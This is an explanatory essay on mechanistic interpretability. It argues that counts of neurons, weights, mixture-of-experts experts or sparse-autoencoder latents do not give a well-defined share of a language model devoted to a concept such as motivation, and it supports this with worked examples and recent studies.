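Guo and colleagues trained Elhage and colleagues' toy model with 10,000 features, of which about 50 were active at a time. In narrow versions of the network, the features split into two groups, one with clear directions and one that the network dropped, leaving directions of almost zero length. All the features were equally frequent and equally important, so only chance during training could determine which ones were dropped. As the researchers increased the width, the dropped group shrank and then disappeared. The width at which it disappeared grew with E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is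 the average number active at once.

The network represented more frequent features first and used more dimensions for them. If language models behave in the same way, the number of dimensions used for the concept of motivation would depend partly on how often the training texts mention people's motives. It would be worth testing whether a feature's frequency predicts its overlaps with other features, and the test wouldn't require assigning a percentage to the concept.

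*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) tried to estimate the room in actual models by counting how many directions can fit into a space if no two overlap by more than a set tolerance. Guha estimated the tolerance from each model's token embeddings, taking the average similarity between pairs of tokens plus two standard deviations. For Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with a width of 4,096, this gave 0.0645. At that tolerance, a formula fitted to random directions allows only about 277 directions, far too few for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Guha then used an optimization method to pack directions more efficiently, fitted a new formula to the results, and arrived at about 40 million directions for the same model.

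That figure is a limit on what is geometrically possible, as Guha stresses, not a count of the features the model has learned. It is also extremely sensitive to the tolerance. At a width of 8,192, the formula gives 240 million directions for a tolerance of 0.05 and 200 trillion for 0.09. If researchers had found exactly 1,000 features related to motivation in a model of that width, those features would make up about 0.0004% of the available directions at the lower tolerance, and a share more than 800,000 times smaller at the higher one.

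## Why counting neurons or weights does not give a share

Measuring feature capacity requires a complete list of a model's features, and nobody has one for a trained model. Neurons are easier to list. GPT-2 small has 36,864 of them, so an investigator could count the ones that respond to the concept of motivation, divide by 36,864 and report a percentage. Most people probably imagine this when they hear that 30% of a model goes to something. The total number of neurons is well defined, but the number assigned to motivation depends on what counts as responding and on how to treat neurons that respond to several things.

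### Ten neurons and three concepts

Suppose a layer has ten neurons. An investigator runs the model on texts about motivation, texts in French and texts made up of questions, and records each neuron's average activation on each kind of text. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Neuron | Motivation | French | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
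| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| **Neurons above 0.25** | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| **Neurons above 0.5** | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| **Neurons above 0.75** | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If a neuron counts as responding when its average is above 0.5, the three percentages add up to 140%, because five neurons are on two lists each. Neuron 10 isn't on any list. The percentages also depend on the choice of cutoff. A cutoff of 0.25 gives motivation 70% of the layer and a total of 190%. A cutoff of 0.65 gives motivation 30%, and a cutoff of 0.75 gives it 20%, with a total of 60%.

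With a cutoff of zero, which might seem less arbitrary than any of these, motivation has 90% of the neurons. The result would be even less informative in GPT-2, where nearly every neuron would count as active for every concept because the nonlinear function hardly ever outputs exactly zero.

Real models show the same overlap. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) ranked GPT-2's neurons by their highest activations on different classes of text, and called the top 30% for each class salient. For the two classes in IMDB, a collection of film reviews, the sets of salient neurons overlapped by more than 60%. Two unrelated selections of 30% would share only about 30% of their members. Some of the excess probably comes from neurons that react strongly to things all film reviews contain. The 30% figure gives no information about the model, because the selection rule assigns 30% of the neurons to every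 class.

Splitting each neuron among the concepts in proportion to its activations fixes the double counting, but the shares then depend on which concepts the investigator includes, and there is no complete list of human concepts. With this split, neuron 1 is 53% motivation, 6% French and 41% questions. Over all ten neurons, motivation gets 32.6%, and the three shares add up to 100%. If the investigator adds a fourth concept, formal writing, and every neuron has an average activation of 0.5 on it, motivation's share falls to 22.7%, although neither the network nor its response to motivation has changed.

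### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Half the neurons in the table pass the 0.5 cutoff for two concepts. Superposition can cause this, since a layer that represents far more features than it has neurons must contain neurons that respond to several. But a neuron can also respond to several features without superposition, so the overlap does not show that the layer represents more features than it has neurons.

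If a layer of two neurons represents French with the direction (1, 1) and questions with (1, −1), both neurons respond to both concepts, so counting neurons assigns 100% of the layer to each concept. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each concept its own neuron, or 50% of the layer.

The feature directions are at right angles before and after the rotation, so each feature has a capacity of one whole dimension in both cases. Shi and colleagues conclude that polysemantic responses are a property of the coordinate system, whereas superposition depends on the overlaps between feature directions.

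Real neurons have a nonlinear function, which gives their axes a special role, but some calculations call for neurons that respond to more than one quantity. A network can multiply x and y by computing (x + y)² and (x − y)², subtracting the second from the first and dividing by four. Both of its neurons respond to both quantities, even though there are as many neurons as quantities.

Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed with theory and experiments that chance can also produce polysemantic neurons, even when a network has ample neurons for all its features. The random starting weights may favour the same neuron for two unrelated features, and training can then strengthen the coincidence. Such coincidences are common. For example, if 100 features each start out strongest on a randomly chosen neuron among 1,000, about five pairs of features will share a neuron.

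A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that the network is short of capacity, and the number of concepts it responds to doesn't show how much of the layer each concept occupies.

Some neurons in language models seem to be polysemantic because of superposition. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They searched the early layers for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security" but not to either word in other combinations. Many neurons seemed to do this almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The sum of three such neurons' activations still separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations the researchers observed. If we counted neurons, we would assign all three to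 "social security", but we would also have to count each of them for many other phrases.

### Detecting French and relying on the detector

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each seemed to respond to only one broader property of a text, such as its language. They trained simple classifiers to recognise French passages from the activations of a limited number of neurons, then reduced that number to one. That neuron was active on French text and little else.

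They then fixed the neuron's activation at zero and measured the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, the loss on French text rose by 8%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, fixing one French neuron at zero raised the loss by 0.2%.

Both models have a neuron that detects French, but the smaller model's predictions depended on it about 40 times as much. The larger model presumably has other ways of getting the same information. In neither case does the neuron's share of the total match its effect. One neuron is about 0.008% of the smaller model's neurons and 0.0002% of the larger one's, so in both models the percentage rise in loss was roughly a thousand times the neuron's share. The similar ratio may be a coincidence, as there are only two models to compare. (Whether the size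 of such an effect could itself serve as a concept's share is a separate question.)

The researchers also warned that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron represents only one concept. Many of the neurons for programming languages don't respond to comments in the code, and the French neuron responds to French names in texts that aren't in French. It is therefore unclear whether the French neuron represents French text or anything strongly associated with France. It might also represent a second concept so rare that random samples of text would never reveal it.

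Larger models may also use more neurons for the same concept. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of words in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for them, while a larger one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet.

### Why the size of the weights is arbitrary

Weights are no easier to assign to concepts than neurons. Each neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 incoming weights, which it multiplies by the 768 numbers of the rescaled residual stream. If the residual stream is a sum of feature directions, the neuron's responses to French and to questions are the dot products of the same 768 weights with two different directions. Generally, no subset of the weights handles only French.

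An investigator might instead label whole neurons and compare the size of their weights, on the theory that more important neurons have larger weights. A simple symmetry makes such comparisons arbitrary. For a neuron with a ReLU, doubling the input to the ReLU exactly doubles its output:

ReLU(2z) = 2 · ReLU(z)

Suppose a neuron has incoming weights 2 and −1, a constant of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3. For the input (1, 1), the ReLU receives 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, and the neuron contributes 2 × 3 = 6 to the next layer. If we double the incoming weights and the constant and halve the outgoing weight to 1.5, the ReLU receives 4, and the contribution is still 4 × 1.5 = 6. The two versions compute the same function, because halving the outgoing weight cancels the doubling when the sum is positive, and both contribute zero otherwise.

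Suppose a layer has one motivation neuron and one French neuron. The absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights add up to 4, and so do those of its outgoing weights. The motivation neuron then has 50% of the total weight. Doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights gives it 67% of the incoming weight, 33% of the outgoing weight and 56% of the two combined. With a factor of 100 instead of 2, it has 99% of the incoming weight and 1% of the outgoing weight. Neither change affects the network's output for any text.

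The symmetry is not exact for GPT-2's neurons, which use a smoother function than the ReLU. But GPT-2's attention heads have an exact equivalent, because the model applies only linear operations to the values before it combines the heads' results. Doubling the matrix and constants that produce the values, and halving the matrix that combines the heads' results, leaves the model's output unchanged.

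Many newer models, such as Llama and Qwen, have gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two numbers. Only the first, called the gate, goes through a nonlinear function. Doubling the weights used to compute the second number and halving the neuron's outgoing weights leaves the model's output unchanged.

Multiplying the size of a neuron's incoming weights by the size of its outgoing weights removes this arbitrariness, because the factor cancels. But the product only measures how strongly the neuron would pass on a signal if it received one. A neuron with a large product might be inactive on almost every text, and correcting for that requires measuring activations over a chosen collection of texts. The investigator would still have to decide which neurons to assign to motivation.

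### If most neurons have one job

Much of the case against counting neurons relies on neurons responding to several concepts at once. In autumn 2026, researchers presented evidence that most neurons in current models mix concepts much less than this suggests.

In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that interpretability researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the evidence. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed shapes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. It also responds to pool tables, but not to the face of a dobermann. In language models, a neuron may start by detecting one pattern and come to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself",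 which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, did a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B. The model's gated neurons can take strongly negative as well as strongly positive values, so the audit treats each sign, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

These percentages depend on the labelling rule, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, so it gets more labels if weak activations count. Cammarata examined small samples more closely, considering only strong activations, and found that about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected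 that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and he still considers several of its examples polysemantic.

The share of neurons that researchers can interpret can change greatly while the network stays the same. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Cammarata now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% have one main meaning. Sampling error on this estimate is only about four percentage points either way. The rest of the difference comes from better tools and different standards. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warns against treating the jump from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like comparison.

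Some standard tests overcount the things a neuron detects. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied common polysemanticity scores to words with several senses. About 57% of the input pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word form, such as "bank" in one text about money and another about a river. A neuron that detects the word itself would be detecting one thing, but these scores would count it as two.

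*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested whether descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternatives were random texts. Most neurons had either one group of functions or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's activity as the dictionaries researchers train for this purpose.

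Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined how neurons affect the output. It found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model makes the name "John" more likely both for a question about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's contribution is the same simple one in both cases, although the texts that activate it suggest a mix of computer security and the Bible.

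This is good evidence that many neurons have short, accurate descriptions, so the case against shares shouldn't depend on neurons being too mixed to describe. Suppose every neuron in GPT-2 small had exactly one function. An investigator could define motivation, go through the 36,864 descriptions and find, say, 737 that fit. The claim "2% of the neurons have functions that fit this definition" would then be well-posed, and another investigator could check it.

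Even so, one job can belong to several human concepts. Cammarata describes a neuron for the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive alternative. That neuron could count as motivation, shopping or emotion. If it counts as all three, the percentages can again add up to more than 100%. To count it only once, somebody has to choose a concept, and the network works without that choice.

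The percentage also wouldn't carry over to other resources, such as parameters or arithmetic. Suppose that 30% of GPT-2 small's neurons were used only for the concept of motivation. Each neuron has 1,537 parameters: 768 incoming weights, one bias and 768 outgoing weights. The motivation neurons would therefore have about 17 million parameters, or 13.7% of the model. They would account for about 14% of the arithmetic per generated token when the context is very short and about 12% when it is full. The attention matrices and the embedding table contain most of the remaining parameters, and the neuron labels don't determine how to divide these among concepts.

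It would also be misleading to call this arithmetic "spent on motivation", because the motivation neurons would require as much computation on a tax table as on a cover letter.

The percentage would be an even worse measure of influence. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on each forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a model's neurons therefore matter little to any one prediction. If 2% of the neurons were for motivation, they could be among the important ones on most lines of a novel or on hardly any.

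inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models have to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Between the smallest and largest models in the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the share was 7.8% of the neurons in the experts that the router had chosen. Including the shared expert, which processes every token, raised it to about 18%, and ranking all of these neurons together brought it to 12%.

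## What a mixture-of-experts router allocates

The claim that 30% of a model goes to motivation sounds most plausible for a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. A dense transformer applies the same matrices to every token, whatever the topic. An MoE model splits each feed-forward block into many separate sets of parameters, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. If the router sent every token about motivation, and no other tokens, to the same few experts, someone could count those experts' parameters and report their share of the model's total.

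The word "expert" encourages this picture, but the mechanism doesn't require experts to have subjects.

### One layer, step by step

OLMoE is a convenient example because its weights, training data and code are all public. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, describe a model with 64 experts in each layer, of which the router picks 8 for each token. The router is a matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the token's vector x gives 64 scores, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

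p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The layer then runs only the eight experts with the largest weights, multiplies each one's output by its weight and adds up the results:

y = Σ p_i E_i(x), summed over the eight chosen experts

If a router gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token, the softmax turns them into weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. When two experts are chosen per token, the output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's, and the layer never computes the other two. Some models pick the experts first and then apply the softmax to only their scores, which changes the two weights to 0.73 and 0.27.

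The router makes this choice separately for every token in every layer, so two neighbouring words can go to entirely different sets of experts. There are about 4.4 billion ways to pick 8 experts out of 64.

Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn very little. Training therefore usually includes a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty for uneven traffic:

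L = n Σ f_i P_i

Here n is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and P_i is the average weight the router gives that expert. With four experts and one chosen per token, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1 when tokens and weights are spread evenly, and 4 when every token goes to one expert with a weight of 1. OLMoE's training adds 0.01 times this penalty to the model's prediction error.

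The formula has no term for what a text is about. It pushes each expert towards an equal share of tokens, so the share an expert handles partly reflects a target that engineers set. Some designs do build in one distinction between kinds of input. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running that model, the router picks 6 of 384 experts and applies a separate adjustment to tokens inside images, so that image tokens don't compete with text for the same experts.

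### Active and total parameters

Developers describe MoE models by their total parameter count and their active parameter count, the number of parameters that process any given token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* and DeepSeek's model card for V4 (2026) give both counts for two current open models, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives them for OpenAI's open models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
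|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 19% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 17% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% |

The active share is well defined, but it is the same for every token. In each layer, OLMoE's router sends a token to eight of its equally sized experts, whether the token comes from a medical report or a plumbing manual. The router determines which parameters process a token but not how many, so a medical text takes as much arithmetic per token as any other.

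The router also has no control over many of the parameters that process each token. In gpt-oss-20b, it picks 4 of 32 experts per layer, so each token uses an eighth of the 19.12 billion feed-forward parameters, or 2.39 billion. Every token also passes through the attention matrices, which have 0.64 billion parameters, and the output matrix, which has about 0.58 billion. Together these make up the 3.61 billion active parameters listed in the model card. About a third of the parameters that process a token are therefore the same for all tokens, and routing records can't be used to divide them among subjects. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also has a shared expert that processes every token alongside the six the router picks.

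### Three percentages for one expert

Suppose a layer has 64 experts of equal size, and the router sends each token to 8 of them. An investigator runs 100,000 tokens through the layer, 5,000 of them from medical texts. One expert processes 12,000 of these tokens, including 1,500 from the medical texts.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the medical tokens visit this expert? | 1,500 / 5,000 | 30% |
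| How much of this expert's traffic is medical? | 1,500 / 12,000 | 12.5% |
| How much of the layer's expert parameters does it hold? | 1 / 64 | 1.6% |

All three figures are well-posed, and another investigator with the same texts would get the same answers. None of them is the share of the model given to medicine, though any of them could easily be misreported that way.

The 30% is the share of medical tokens routed to this expert. Each token visits eight experts, so these shares add up to 800% across all 64 experts. The expert also handles 10,500 non-medical tokens. The 12.5%, which is the medical share of the expert's traffic, depends heavily on the choice of texts. If half the tokens were medical and the routing rates stayed the same, that share would be 73%. The 1.6% is a real share of the parameters, but every expert in the layer has the same share, including any that never receive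 a medical token.

A more careful rule would combine the last two figures. It would credit medicine with 12.5% of this expert's parameters, which is 0.2% of the layer's expert parameters, then do the same for the other 63 experts and add up the results. The shares of all subjects would then add up to 100%.

But suppose the load balancing works perfectly, so that each expert handles 12,500 tokens. The 5,000 medical tokens make 40,000 visits in total, and medicine's share is

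(40,000 / 12,500) / 64 = 5%

This is the percentage of medical tokens in the investigator's texts. The answer is 5% whether the medical tokens all go to the same eight experts or spread evenly over all 64, so the share contains no information about the model. Real load balancing is imperfect, so actual results would differ somewhat from 5%, but the difference would mostly reflect which experts happened to receive more tokens overall.

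### Do experts have subjects?

A count of experts would be more informative if each expert dealt with one subject. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether this is true of gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE in *RouterInterp*. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, is a candidate feature of the model.

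For each expert, the researchers found the 20 latents that best predicted when the router would pick it. A language model described each latent, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, its 20 latents should fall into one cluster. Random assignment would spread them across about 16.6. In the deepest layer tested of each model, an expert's latents fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

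Experts are more coherent than random collections, but much closer to random than to having one subject each. One expert responded to both instructions in C code and spices and herbs, and another to medical conditions and electronic components. Predicting a single cluster per expert is rather strict, since a medical expert might have latents for anatomy, diseases and surgery in three different clusters. The number of clusters also depends on how finely the researchers sorted the descriptions. But a broad subject is unlikely to explain why the same expert responded to spices and C code.

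The team also sent about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, a large collection of texts, through gpt-oss-20b. For each expert and each part, they divided the part's share of the expert's traffic by the part's share of all tokens. In the medical example, this ratio would be 12.5% / 5% = 2.5. The ratios clustered around 1, whereas most would be near zero and a few very large if experts matched the parts of the Pile. Some experts did have much higher ratios for code from GitHub or for scientific papers.

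One of two explanations Lasy and colleagues offer for such mixed experts is that features interfere when they are active together. Herbs and C code rarely occur in the same passage, so an expert can handle both with little risk of confusing them. Two branches of medicine often occur together and would interfere more.

The other explanation is load balancing. A small batch of training text contains only a few documents and therefore only a few subjects. If the penalty applies to uneven traffic within each batch, the router has to spread a single medical article over many experts and can't reserve some of them for subjects that appear in later batches.

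Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) provide some evidence for the second explanation in *EMO*, where they tried to train a model whose experts would group by subject. When they balanced traffic over only a few documents at a time, training became unstable because the penalty worked against keeping each document within a small group of experts. Balancing over many documents removed most of the conflict. But their ordinary MoE model, which also seems to have been balanced over many documents, still sorted tokens by features such as whether they were prepositions, proper names or definite articles. So load balancing over small batches is probably not the whole explanation.

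### The case for specialisation

There is also good evidence, some of it from toy models, that experts specialise. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues predicted that MoE models might have less superposition than dense ones, because a model that runs only a few of its neurons for each token can have more neurons for the same compute.

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested the idea by adding several experts and a router to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. One comparison used 20 features. The dense network had six dimensions, and the MoE network had three experts with two dimensions each. The dense network represented ten features and the MoE network eight. Any two features could interfere in the dense network, but only those within the same expert could in the MoE network.

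In a larger comparison with 100 features, the researchers held total parameters equal and divided 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, fewer features shared each dimension. The dense network had the most superposition and the lowest error, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

In these experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues extend the exact measure of feature capacity to MoE models. They calculate the fraction of a dimension that each feature has in each expert, and the fractions add up to roughly the total number of dimensions across all experts. In the toy model, a feature's share is therefore as well defined as in the dense case, and defining it still requires a complete list of features.

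The toy results don't contradict *RouterInterp*. They concern how cleanly an expert represents its features, while the clusters concern whether those features belong to one subject. An expert could dedicate one dimension to herbs and another to C code, with no interference between them, and still cover two unrelated subjects.

The best evidence from full-sized models concerns neurons within experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined six MoE models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. They scored each neuron by how much it added to the layer's output, taking into account the router's weight for its expert, and selected the top 6.25% for each kind of text. The sets they selected using two separate samples of the same kind of text overlapped by 58–74%, while sets for different kinds of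 text overlapped by 15–24%. Random sets would have overlapped by about 6%.

These neurons were concentrated in certain experts. For each kind of text, the team took the neurons selected only for that kind and identified the experts that held unusually many of them. These made up 13–23% of all experts but contained 66–83% of the neurons. On new texts, they also received a larger share of the traffic from their own kind of text than from the others, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model.

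Zhou and colleagues conclude that experts are used for several domains, but disproportionately for those whose neurons they hold. This fits the findings of both Lasy and colleagues and Muennighoff and colleagues, who reported that OLMoE's experts do specialise by domain. An expert can receive far more medical text than average even when most of the text it processes is not medical.

The 6.25% is the researchers' cutoff, not medicine's share of the neurons, and they also tried 1%, 3.125% and 12.5%.

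In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) ranked the experts in each of ten models by how often they were active on mathematics questions and how strongly they favoured the words that mattered most to the model's predictions. They then tripled the router's weight for the top expert. Performance on a sample of mathematics questions improved in all ten models, by 3% to 45%. These gains are reasonable evidence that the expert does something useful for mathematics, which the ranking alone would not show, because some expert always ranks first. They don't show that it does only mathematics, or that the other experts don't contribute.

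Experts may specialise more clearly by language than by subject. *OpenMoE* (2024) found little specialisation by domain in an earlier open model, but relatively clear specialisation by natural language and even stronger specialisation by particular tokens, regardless of context. Studies often fix the number of experts per language in advance, so that number isn't a finding. For example, *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) selects a set number of the most frequently used experts for each language in each layer. It then calls an expert exclusive to a language if that language dominates the tokens routed to it.

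Lasy and colleagues accept that some experts are preferentially active on one language. They argue that such findings show that an expert helps process Spanish, for example, but not that it processes only Spanish. They expect Spanish to be a small fraction of what it processes across a broader range of texts.

Subjects may also be the wrong categories for describing what experts do. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts in the deep layers of OLMoE mostly perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Such an expert can receive tokens from any subject, so measuring its contribution to physics would require deciding how much of a closing bracket in a physics paper counts as physics.

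### One expert per subject

A developer could avoid some of these problems by building the subjects into the model. Wang and colleagues partly did this with EMO, a model with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. During training, they restricted all the tokens in a document to experts from one limited pool, which could differ between documents. Nobody labelled the documents by subject, but the experts formed groups for topics such as health, news reporting and US politics.

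The team then kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to each subject and tested the model on exam questions in that subject. Accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for an ordinary MoE model. With an eighth of the experts, the drops were about 3 and 15 points, respectively.

This makes a new kind of claim well-posed, for example that a quarter of EMO's experts are enough to answer physics questions with a loss of about one point. But those experts aren't reserved for physics. One of the tests covered 16 subjects, so assigning a quarter of the experts to each would add up to 400%. The percentage also depends on how large a loss one accepts. If a three-point loss is acceptable, physics would need only an eighth of the experts.

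Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) came closer to one expert per subject in *FlexOlmo*. They copied the feed-forward blocks of a model trained on public web text to make seven new experts, then trained each on a different collection: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics or Reddit posts. They froze the attention matrices and the original public expert, so each collection changed only its own expert and the router's row for that expert.

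The finished model has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active when it uses four of its eight experts. The four inactive experts must hold the other 17 billion, or about 4.25 billion each. So the expert trained on news has between 11% and 12% of the model's parameters. This is a real share, and it doesn't depend on any test texts. Removing the expert also removes the influence of the news collection.

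However, the researchers fixed this share before training began. The mathematics expert is as large as the others, even though mathematics was the smallest of the seven collections. The share also doesn't measure how much of the model's ability to write news depends on the news expert. When the researchers removed that expert, performance on news writing fell and other tasks hardly changed. But the original public model, which had no news expert, already scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model. The router also often sent mathematical texts to the public expert as well as the mathematics expert.

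Training on one subject also improved the model's performance in another. Training on the mathematics collection alone raised the average score on four coding tests from 1.1 to 15.8, while training on the code collection raised it to 21.0. Someone could reasonably credit part of the mathematics expert to programming, but the design has no rule for how much.

A developer could add a motivation expert in the same way, by training a new copy on texts about people's motives. "The motivation expert has 10% of the parameters" would then be true or false. But news reports, novels and Reddit posts also describe people's motives, so the experts trained on them would learn about motivation too. The 10% would be the share of the expert trained on one collection of texts, and the concept of motivation would still have no share of its own.

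## Whether sparse-autoencoder feature counts can give a share

Engineers fix the size of an expert before training, so it is easy to state, but we can learn little about concepts from it. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), by contrast, on the activations of a finished language model, and many SAE latents have labels such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "sadness".

A researcher could count the latents whose labels concern motivation and divide by the total. If 600 of 30,000 latents qualified, motivation's share would be 2%.

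The proposal also responds to a problem with feature capacity, which changes when someone describes the same activations with a different list of features. Training an SAE is a precise way to search for the most economical list, because it minimises a loss that penalises less economical descriptions.

### From an activation to a sparse code and back

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation h and computes a strength for each latent:

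z_i = ReLU(e_i · h + b_i)

Here e_i is a learned vector and b_i a learned constant. The list of all the strengths is the sparse code, and nearly all of its entries are zero for any given token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few latents that are active:

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_n d_n

Each d_i is the direction of one latent, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

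|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ z_i |d_i|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity, and the researcher sets λ to control how much accuracy to trade for a sparser code. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this loss to study Claude 3 Sonnet. In the penalty, they multiplied each strength by the length of its direction so that training couldn't lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Another common design, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and instead keeps only the k largest strengths for each token.

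In the earlier two-neuron example, French along (1, 1) with strength 3 and a question along (1, −1) with strength 1 gave the activation (4, 2). An SAE with a latent along each direction would recover the strengths 3 and 1, although neither can be read from a single neuron.

The researcher also chooses n, the number of latents (the dictionary width). No property of the language model determines this number, which is the denominator of the proposed share.

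### Three dictionaries for one model

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of three widths on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Many latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest, each covering something more specific. This is called feature splitting. The numbers allow a small test of the proposal:

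| Dictionary width | Dead latents | San Francisco latents | Per 10 million latents | Per 10 million live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11 | 3.3 | 9.4 |

San Francisco's share of all latents falls to about a third of its original value, but its share of live latents ends up almost where it started. If every concept split at the same rate, each concept's share of live latents would be the same at any width.

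But concepts don't all split at the same rate. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco ones, and the smallest had nothing like them. Templeton and colleagues found that whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it occurred in the training data. Frequently mentioned chemical elements almost always had one, while rarely mentioned elements didn't. As a rule of thumb, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

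As an SAE's dictionary grows, a subject with many rare items should take up a larger share of the latents, and a subject with a few common items should take up a smaller one. The share for motivation could rise or fall, depending on whether its latents represent everyday wanting or unusual ambitions. The count also depends partly on which texts the researcher chose to train the SAE. The team couldn't tell how much this choice mattered compared with Claude's own training texts, because the two collections were very similar.

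### Splitting and absorption

Splitting happens with very simple properties too. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for SAE latents that detect a token's first letter in the open model Gemma 2 2B. For the letter L, one SAE had separate latents for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and capital "L". The researchers didn't consider this a problem for interpretation, since both latents are easy to identify, but a feature count would include the same property twice.

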